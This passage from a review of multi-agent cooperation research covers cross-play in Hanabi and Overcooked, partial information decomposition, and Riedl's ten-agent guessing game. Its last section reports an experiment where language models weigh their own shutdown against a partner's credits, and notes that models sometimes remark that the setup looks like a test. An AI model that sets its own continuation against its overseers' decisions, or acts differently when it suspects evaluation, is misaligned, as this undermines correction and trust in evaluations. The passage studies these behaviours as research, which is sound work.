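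The contrast was even greater with four players. Agents trained with the small bonus scored 24.59 together and 0.31 with players from other runs. With the larger bonus, the first score fell slightly to 24.34, while the second rose to 24.10.

Forkel and colleagues also found that agents without memory needed a much larger bonus before separate runs became compatible. They suggest that an agent that remembers only its last observation has to rely on very specialised codes. Tessera and colleagues found that memory did not significantly raise the score in Hanabi, but it may still make a large difference to whether agents from separate runs can play together.

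Agents from different runs of one program are still very similar partners, so Wolski and colleagues compared eleven versions of Other-Play, with different network designs and settings, in Yokai, another cooperative card game. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. Cross-play between runs therefore seems to be a reasonable substitute for cross-play between separately written programs, at least for this method.

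It is a poor substitute for people. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, paired several kinds of Hanabi agent with bots trained on records of human games and with a bot that follows written conventions popular among human players. Some of the agents were ordinary programs. A language model wrote each one, tested it in games with copies of itself and revised it for up to two hours.

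| Agent | Self-play | Other runs | Bots trained on human games | Bot with human conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO, larger bonus | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| The same, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Network guided by GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

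The IPPO agents played almost perfectly with partners from other runs but very badly with the convention-following bot. Training had removed the differences between runs, but it hadn't taught the agents what a human player means by a hint. So Chirra and colleagues treat a high score with partners from other runs as necessary but not sufficient for working with strangers.

The best agent was a neural network trained by self-play, with a penalty for departing from what the language model's program would have done. This combined the program's conventions with the network's skill. Giving Claude Fable 5.1 the written conventions helped a great deal with the bot that uses them, but slightly lowered the score with the bots trained on human games, whose habits may differ.

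### Is a private convention a failure of cooperation?

An agent that uses a private code is plainly cooperating with its training partner. Its hints carry information and change what the partner does. Since neither player can see its own cards, the pair could hardly score 24 otherwise. A self-play score of 23.97 is therefore good evidence of teamwork, unlike a high SMAC win rate. But it doesn't show who else could take the partner's place, which is a failure of generality.

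Avoiding conventions can also make a team worse. Forkel and colleagues use a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob earns 10 for naming it correctly and loses 10 for naming it wrongly. Alice can switch a light on or off for free, or pay 3 to show Bob the animal. A pair that has agreed on what the light means earns 10. Without an agreement, their best option is to pay, which earns 7, because strangers who use the light would interpret it the same way only half the time and earn 0 on average.

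Hanabi shows a similar loss. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) trains agents to interpret earlier moves as if a fixed reference policy had made them, which at the first level prevents conventions from forming. In three-player games, these agents scored 20.52 in self-play and 20.41 in cross-play, while Other-Play agents scored 23.98 and 17.36. Conventions probably account for much of Other-Play's 3.5-point lead in self-play, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

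People also agree on conventions before a game. We would still say two bridge partners are cooperating even if a newcomer couldn't follow their bidding.

The charge is fairer against an agent that sticks to its code after a new partner has clearly misread it. People notice the misreading and try something else. Chirra and colleagues tested this in layouts of Overcooked V2 where cooks have to settle on a convention during the game. In one layout, agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 145 with their own partners and −81 with others. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 174 with their own partners and 172 with others. Some of these programs signalled which convention they would use, checked whether the partner was following it, and switched if not.

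How much this matters depends on where the agents will work. A private code does no harm if every robot in a warehouse comes from the same training run, but it causes trouble when one breaks down and its replacement comes from a later run.

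## Groups of language-model agents: separating shared from complementary information

A hint in Hanabi is useful because each player knows something the other doesn't. Two lookouts facing the same way can't help each other like this because they see the same things. Mutual information doesn't show whether two agents know the same thing, like the lookouts, or have to pool what they know, like the Hanabi players.

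Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced partial information decomposition in 2010 to try to separate shared from complementary information. Researchers have recently applied it to groups of language-model agents, including groups that succeed about equally often.

### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

The method starts with two sources, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a target, $Y$. The sources might be what two robots are doing now, and the target what the team does next. The method divides the information that the sources carry about the target into four parts:

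- Redundant information is available from either source, as when two newspapers print the same football result.
- Unique information is available from one source and not the other, so each source has its own amount.
- Synergistic information is available only from both sources together. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, give the example of an encrypted letter and a second letter that explains how to decrypt it.

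Writing these parts as Red, Un₁, Un₂ and Syn, the equations are

$$I(X_1; Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_1, \qquad I(X_2; Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_2,$$

$$I(X_1, X_2; Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_1 + \text{Un}_2 + \text{Syn}.$$

An investigator can estimate the three quantities on the left from data. But there are four unknowns on the right, so the investigator also needs a rule for one of them. A popular choice is the minimum rule, which sets the redundancy equal to the smaller of the two single-source values:

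$$\text{Red} = \min\{I(X_1; Y),\, I(X_2; Y)\}.$$

Suppose one source carries 0.3 bits about the target, the other carries 0.5, and the two together carry 0.9. The redundancy is then 0.3, the unique parts are 0 and 0.2, and the remaining 0.4 is synergy. In effect, the rule assumes that the less informative source carries no unique information about the target.

Two robots can carry the same information about the team's next move even if neither could do the other's job, so redundant information does not show that either robot is redundant.

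### Three cases with fair coins

The three cases below use fair coins, and all values are in bits.

| Target | Each source alone | Both sources | Redundant | Unique | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coin that both sources copy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether two independent coins differ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The pair of independent coins, minimum rule | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The pair of independent coins, several other rules | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 each | 0 |

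When both sources copy the target, either one is enough to know it, so all the information is redundant. When the target is whether two fair coins differ (their exclusive-or), seeing one coin tells you nothing about the answer, but seeing both determines it, so the coins carry 1 bit of synergy.

In the last case, the target is the result of both coins, such as "heads, tails". Each source carries 1 bit about the target, so the minimum rule counts that bit as redundant and leaves nothing unique. The total is 2 bits, so the remaining bit is synergy. This is odd because the coins are independent. It happens because the rule compares only the amount of information each source carries about the target, without checking whether it is the same information. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026) shows that several established alternatives assign no redundancy or synergy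 here, which leaves 1 unique bit for each coin.

This matters for robots that work independently. Suppose each of two robots tosses a coin every morning to choose a side of the warehouse, then stays there all day. The sources are the robots' sides at noon, and the target is the pair of sides an hour later. Over many days, the minimum rule gives 1 bit of synergy, even though the robots never interact. Under the other definitions, each robot carries 1 bit about its own future, which seems a much better description. Liardi and colleagues use a similar example, with two time series that each depend on their own past but hardly on each other.

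A rule that handles this case may still fail on others. Suppose each source contains the results of two coin flips, one shared by both sources and one private. The target is the shared coin's result together with whether the private coins differ. As before, each source carries 1 bit about the target and the two together carry 2. But here the natural answer is 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, so no rule that uses only those three numbers can be right in both cases.

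### Why the team score is a poor target

The team score can be a poor target, even though cooperation is supposed to improve it. Sources can't carry more information about a target than there is uncertainty in it. If a team always succeeds, its score has zero entropy, so the agents' actions carry no information about it. If the team succeeds 99% of the time, there are still only about 0.08 bits to divide between shared and complementary information.

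Measuring synergy about the score can be misleading, as the market stall shows. The score is 1 when the robots choose different sides, so it is the exclusive-or of their choices. Two untrained robots that each toss a coin succeed half the time and have 1 bit of synergy about the score. Teams A, B and C have none, because they never fail and their score therefore never varies.

A behavioural target, such as the team's future state, avoids this problem because behaviour can vary when the score doesn't. The investigator still has to choose how far ahead to look. If the target is the next round, Team B has 1 bit of redundant information, since we can predict where both robots will go from either robot's side. Team C has no information of any kind about the next round, because its first robot tosses a fresh coin every time. To detect the second robot's response to the first in Team C, the investigator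 would have to look between the first robot's move and the second's.

### Ten agents and a hidden number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) used behavioural targets to study groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent guesses a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten guesses have to add up to a hidden number. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They can't talk to each other, see each other's guesses or find out how many agents are in the group.

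Agents that all use the same sensible strategy can get stuck. Suppose ten agents' guesses must add up to a hidden number, 127, and every agent repeatedly halves the range of possible answers. They all guess 25, then 12, 18, 15 and 13. The group can then alternate forever between guessing 12 each, which totals 120, and 13 each, which totals 130. They can reach 127 only if their guesses differ, for example if three agents guess 12 and seven guess 13. Earlier research found that groups of people reliably solve this game by taking on different roles.

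Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts:

- The plain prompt explained the game and recommended halving the range.
- The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music.
- The third prompt kept the personas and asked agents to think about what others might guess and adjust their own guesses to complement them.

The success rates did not differ significantly, so the score gave no reason to think that the groups worked differently.

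### Testing for emergence

Riedl then tested the groups for *emergence*, which here means that the group's behaviour carries predictive information that its members don't carry individually. The calculations used each guess minus an equal share of the hidden number. If the hidden number is 127, the equal share is 12.7, so a guess of 15 counts as $+2.3$. Riedl sorted these values into two bins, low and high, to keep the number of combinations manageable.

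One test, emergence capacity, treats two agents' current guesses as the sources and their next two guesses as the target. It calculates the synergy for each of the 45 pairs in a group and takes the median.

Another, the practical criterion, asks whether the group's current error predicts its next error better than the members' separate contributions do:

$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{n} I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1}).$$

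$V_t$ is the group's error in round $t$, and $X_{k,t}$ is agent $k$'s guess, adjusted as above. A positive value counts as evidence of synergy. A negative value is inconclusive, because the sum counts shared information once for every agent that has it. For example, suppose the group's error provides 1 bit of information about the next error, enough to predict it perfectly, and each of ten identical agents provides the same bit. The result is then $1 - 10 = -9$.

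Riedl also measured how well three agents' guesses together predict the group's next error, and how much the third agent adds to the best pair's prediction. He then used a standard statistical model to test for lasting differences between agents, such as one always guessing higher than the others.

| | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant emergence capacity | 37% | 44% | 18% |
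| Three agents predict the next group error | no | no | yes |
| Lasting differences between agents | fewest | more | most |

Riedl concludes that the third prompt turned a collection of individuals into an integrated group with complementary roles. The evidence is better for integration than for synergy. These groups had the most predictable errors, but they passed the emergence-capacity test least often, and a third agent added nothing to the best pair. Riedl describes them as aligned in pairs and "informationally redundant". Predictability isn't necessarily useful, since a group that alternates between 120 and 130 has very predictable errors and never wins.

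The practical criterion was positive for all three prompts, but the effect was weak in any one group. Only about 3.5% of the groups passed individually, fewer than the 5% expected by chance if there were no effect. The evidence comes from combining small tendencies across 600 groups.

### What the shuffled records rule out

Estimates from short records tend to be too high, so an estimate may be positive only because the record is short. Riedl therefore compared the real records with shuffled ones (null models) to see what values to expect when a particular pattern is missing.

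Swapping the guesses among agents within each round keeps the group's total but removes any lasting roles. Shuffling blocks of rounds, with all the agents' guesses moved together, disrupts the connection between one round and the next. If the real record gives a higher value than the shuffled ones, the pattern that the shuffling removed probably contributed to it.

Shuffling the rounds for all agents together also erases each agent's habits from the record. Two warehouse robots that persist in their habits and ignore each other would therefore have more synergy under the minimum rule in the real record than in the shuffled one. A better comparison would shift one agent's record by some number of rounds relative to the other's, which keeps both sets of habits but breaks any connection between the agents. Riedl's main text describes a shuffle of this kind, but the procedure in the appendix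 moves all the agents together.

Riedl made two further corrections, removing steady trends from each agent's guesses in one and subtracting the behaviour of simulated agents that only halve the range in the other. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three bins instead of two, the conclusion about emergence capacity depended on the correction. With trends removed, the plain and persona groups passed and the third condition did not ($p = 0.991$). With the simulated behaviour subtracted, only the third condition passed ($p = 0.025$). Riedl considers the second comparison stricter and trusts it more. That may be right, but the result is not yet secure because it reverses with the choice of baseline.

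Any synergy in this game would also be hard to interpret. The agents interact because each guess can influence the shared feedback, but that feedback could also act as a common cause, like Team B's clock.

### Synergy, redundancy and success

Riedl used a regression to test whether these measures predicted which groups would succeed. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success alone, but their interaction did, with a coefficient of 0.24 ($p = 0.014$). Since $e^{0.24} \approx 1.27$, each extra unit of redundancy raised the odds ratio associated with a unit of synergy by about 27%. Riedl's explanation is that a group needs agents that work toward the same goal and also contribute different things. For example, if the guesses must sum to 127, ten agents who all guess 13 will miss by 3, and ten who guess at random will rarely succeed.

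The regression used only the first ten rounds. A group stops playing when it succeeds, so over a whole game the unsuccessful groups have longer to develop any pattern, and synergy could appear to cause failure. Stopping at round ten avoids this but leaves very little data. Ten rounds contain only nine transitions between rounds, while two agents' current and next guesses have 16 possible combinations even with only two bins. Taking the median over 45 pairs helps somewhat. About 23% of the groups finished before round ten and had no measurement, so Riedl weighted the remaining groups to compensate.

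The interaction is therefore a promising result, but it comes from one game and needs to be replicated. Riedl also estimated that the third prompt improved success by 3.4 percentage points by increasing synergy, which was just short of statistical significance ($p = 0.053$).

Four other language models played 100 games with each prompt.

| Model | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
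|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

With Gemini and Qwen3, personas seem to have improved the score, but asking the agents to think about each other brought no further gain. Qwen3's reasoning sometimes went in circles: 8 was too low, 9 was too high, and guesses had to be whole numbers. It often included the possibility that the others' guesses had changed, but didn't reach a decision about how to respond. Riedl had to instruct the model to repeat its last guess if it kept reconsidering.

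### Prompted groups and trained teams

Riedl prompted these groups but did not train them on the task. The results show that different instructions can change how existing models behave together, but they do not establish what a team would learn from a shared reward.

Researchers have used information decomposition with reinforcement learning, but the closest examples look inside a single agent. *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) applies it to agents' policy networks and finds that a measure of emergence in them predicts the final reward. The sources are parts of one network, so the result does not apply directly to teamwork. *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning* (2022) studies small networks, some of them trained by reinforcement learning, and links synergy to combining different kinds of input. *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning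 Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* uses the decomposition to track an agent's autonomy during training.

*FlowMAS* (2026) trains a system that designs workflows for several language-model agents, and part of the reward favours synergy. But it calculates that part of the reward from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent text, rather than from estimated mutual information. The measure by Selmonaj and colleagues applies to trained teams but doesn't separate shared from complementary information.

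A good first test of the decomposition on trained teams would be to compare the two Overcooked pairs that both scored 120, one with about ten useful handovers and the other with about two. Their records already contain an independent count of who helped whom. If the decomposition couldn't distinguish those pairs, there would be little reason to trust it where nobody can count handovers.

### The case for grounding emergence in information

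In October 2026, Riedl and Rosas argued in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that the whole field should adopt this vocabulary. They object that researchers use "synergy" and "emergence" for many different things, including interactions between parts of a network, the advantage of a team over a single agent, and the gains people make when working with AI. Without a common definition, nobody can compare these claims or properly dispute them.

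One proposal is to call a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to the task. A claim of emergence could then be shown false, and a team would not qualify just by outscoring one agent.

Riedl and Rosas support the proposal with work on language models' internal parts. In several model families, pairs of components in the middle layers had more synergy, while those in the early and late layers had more redundancy. Disabling the synergistic components damaged performance on complex tasks more than disabling the redundant ones. This is stronger evidence than the guessing game because the experimenters intervened on the components that the measure identified.

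Based on the proposal, Riedl and Rosas also expect shared rewards to increase synergy and individual rewards to make agents more independent. They expect agents that see only part of their surroundings to develop more synergy than agents that see everything. Both predictions would be straightforward to test with reinforcement learning.

They think the decomposition can clarify what simpler tests detect, even when nobody can calculate it in full, but they don't want it to replace existing measures. They also say that researchers who report a decomposition should justify their choice of parts, target and time gap, compare the result with a suitable null model, and try a second definition of redundancy that could give a different result.

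Riedl's experiment doesn't clearly meet that last requirement. It used the minimum rule and Williams and Beer's original definition, which takes a minimum separately for each outcome of the target. Both find 1 bit of synergy between independent coins. They also gave the same answer in all eleven of the examples from Van Santen and colleagues where the choice of definition could matter, so their agreement is weak evidence that the synergy is real.

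### Rival definitions and larger groups

The most serious objection is that experts disagree about what redundancy is. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus. More data won't settle the matter, because some of the reasonable requirements conflict. With three or more sources, for example, no definition can satisfy all of these:

- The order of the sources doesn't matter.
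- The redundancy of a single source equals its mutual information with the target.
- No part of the decomposition is negative.
- Renaming the target's outcomes changes nothing.
- Two independent coins share no information about their pair.

Renaming causes trouble because it can hide that the target has two separate parts. If we call the four results of two coin flips A, B, C and D, it is less obvious that the coins give information about different parts of the target. Some researchers conclude that independent sources can share information after all, while others say that the meaning of the outcomes should count.

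For two sources, however, an investigator can avoid choosing a definition. Subtracting the equations gives

$$\text{Red} - \text{Syn} = I(X_1; Y) + I(X_2; Y) - I(X_1, X_2; Y),$$

so the difference between redundancy and synergy is the same under every definition. Van Santen and colleagues use this to calculate the lowest and highest values each part can take without any part being negative. Suppose a door opens only when two independent coins both show heads. Each coin carries 0.311 bits about the door and both together carry 0.811, so there must be at least $0.811 - 0.622 = 0.189$ bits of synergy. The minimum rule gives 0.5, the highest possible value.

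For the two independent warehouse robots, the lower limit on synergy is zero, so an investigator who reported the range from 0 to 1 bit would have no grounds for saying that they worked together. Reporting the range could miss real synergy when redundancy is equally large, as in the example with shared and private coins, but it would prevent the investigator from wrongly concluding that the robots cooperated.

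Larger teams are also harder to analyze because the number of parts grows rapidly with the number of sources. Two sources have four parts, three have 18, four have 166, five have 7,579 and six have more than seven million. Riedl and Rosas describe the full calculation as intractable for six or more sources, which would rule it out for a group of ten agents.

Investigators can examine pairs instead, as Riedl did, but pairwise tests miss information that only larger groups carry. Suppose three agents each toss a coin, and the target is whether the number of heads is odd. All three tosses together determine the answer, but no agent or pair carries any information about it, so every pairwise test would find nothing. Testing triplets would work here but would miss the same arrangement with four agents. The practical criterion can detect synergy in groups of any size, but shared information can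 hide that synergy.

Like other measures computed from recorded behaviour, the decomposition can't establish causes, so Riedl and Rosas recommend an intervention, such as changing a prompt, before making a causal claim. Because Riedl assigned prompts at random, the experiment can show what effect they had, but not whether synergy made any group succeed.

### Why an agent cooperates

Agents can also cooperate for different reasons. One may help a partner because it expects a favour in return, and another because it gives weight to the partner's interests. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, October 2026) proposes experiments to tell such motives apart. It defines a motive as whatever best explains an agent's choices, so the experiments don't depend on what an agent says about itself.

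They suggest four approaches:

- Change how much the agent stands to gain from cooperating, for example by making its choices public. If it becomes more generous, reputation probably matters to it.
- Let the agent give its partner something with little practical use, such as a more enjoyable task. Generosity is then harder to explain as an investment.
- Change how close the partner seems without changing what the agent can gain. If its behaviour changes, it probably gives some weight to the partner's interests.
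- Change the partner in a way that should alter the benefits of cooperating. If the agent's behaviour stays the same, self-interest is a less likely explanation, unless two effects happen to cancel.

Perrault and Wilder tried these ideas in a simulated economy where language models earn credits and pay 10 per round to keep running. A model whose balance falls below zero shuts down. In one example, the model has 9 credits and its partner has 20. The model can take 1 credit for itself, which leaves it with 0 after the payment and keeps it running, or it can give its partner 100 credits and shut down.

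When the prompt described the partner as the model's own "continuation", GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 both valued the partner's credits as much as their own. With other partners, Sol was more generous when future partners would see its choices. This made little difference to Fable, which was already generous to nearly everyone. Perrault and Wilder conclude that Sol's cooperation with more distant partners is mainly self-interested and that Fable's mostly isn't. GLM 5.3 behaved more like Sol, showing some concern for every partner and more generosity when its choices were public.

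Sol also often accepted its own shutdown to earn 10,000 credits for a "continuation", but almost never for a "fork", although the prompt described both as copies with the same history. Perrault and Wilder take this as a sign of concern for others that depends on how close the other seems. But a model might treat its continuation as its later self, in which case accepting shutdown would be self-interest. We can't use the experiment to choose between these readings without first settling what counts as "self" for a model that can be copied.

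The results may not extend beyond this setting. Perrault and Wilder found that small changes in framing could greatly alter the models' behaviour, and some models' responses included comments that the situation looked like a test. These comments appeared in 19% of GLM's responses under ordinary conditions and in 46% when the prompt described the situation as an evaluation.

Like Riedl's groups, these models responded to prompts and did not train together on the task. When agents do train on a shared reward, the distinction between the two motives hardly matters during training, because anything that helps the partner score also raises the agent's own reward. It would matter if an engineer later gave each agent its own goal. An agent that had learned to help only because helping raised its own reward might then stop, and neither its old team score nor its record of handovers would have predicted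 the change.
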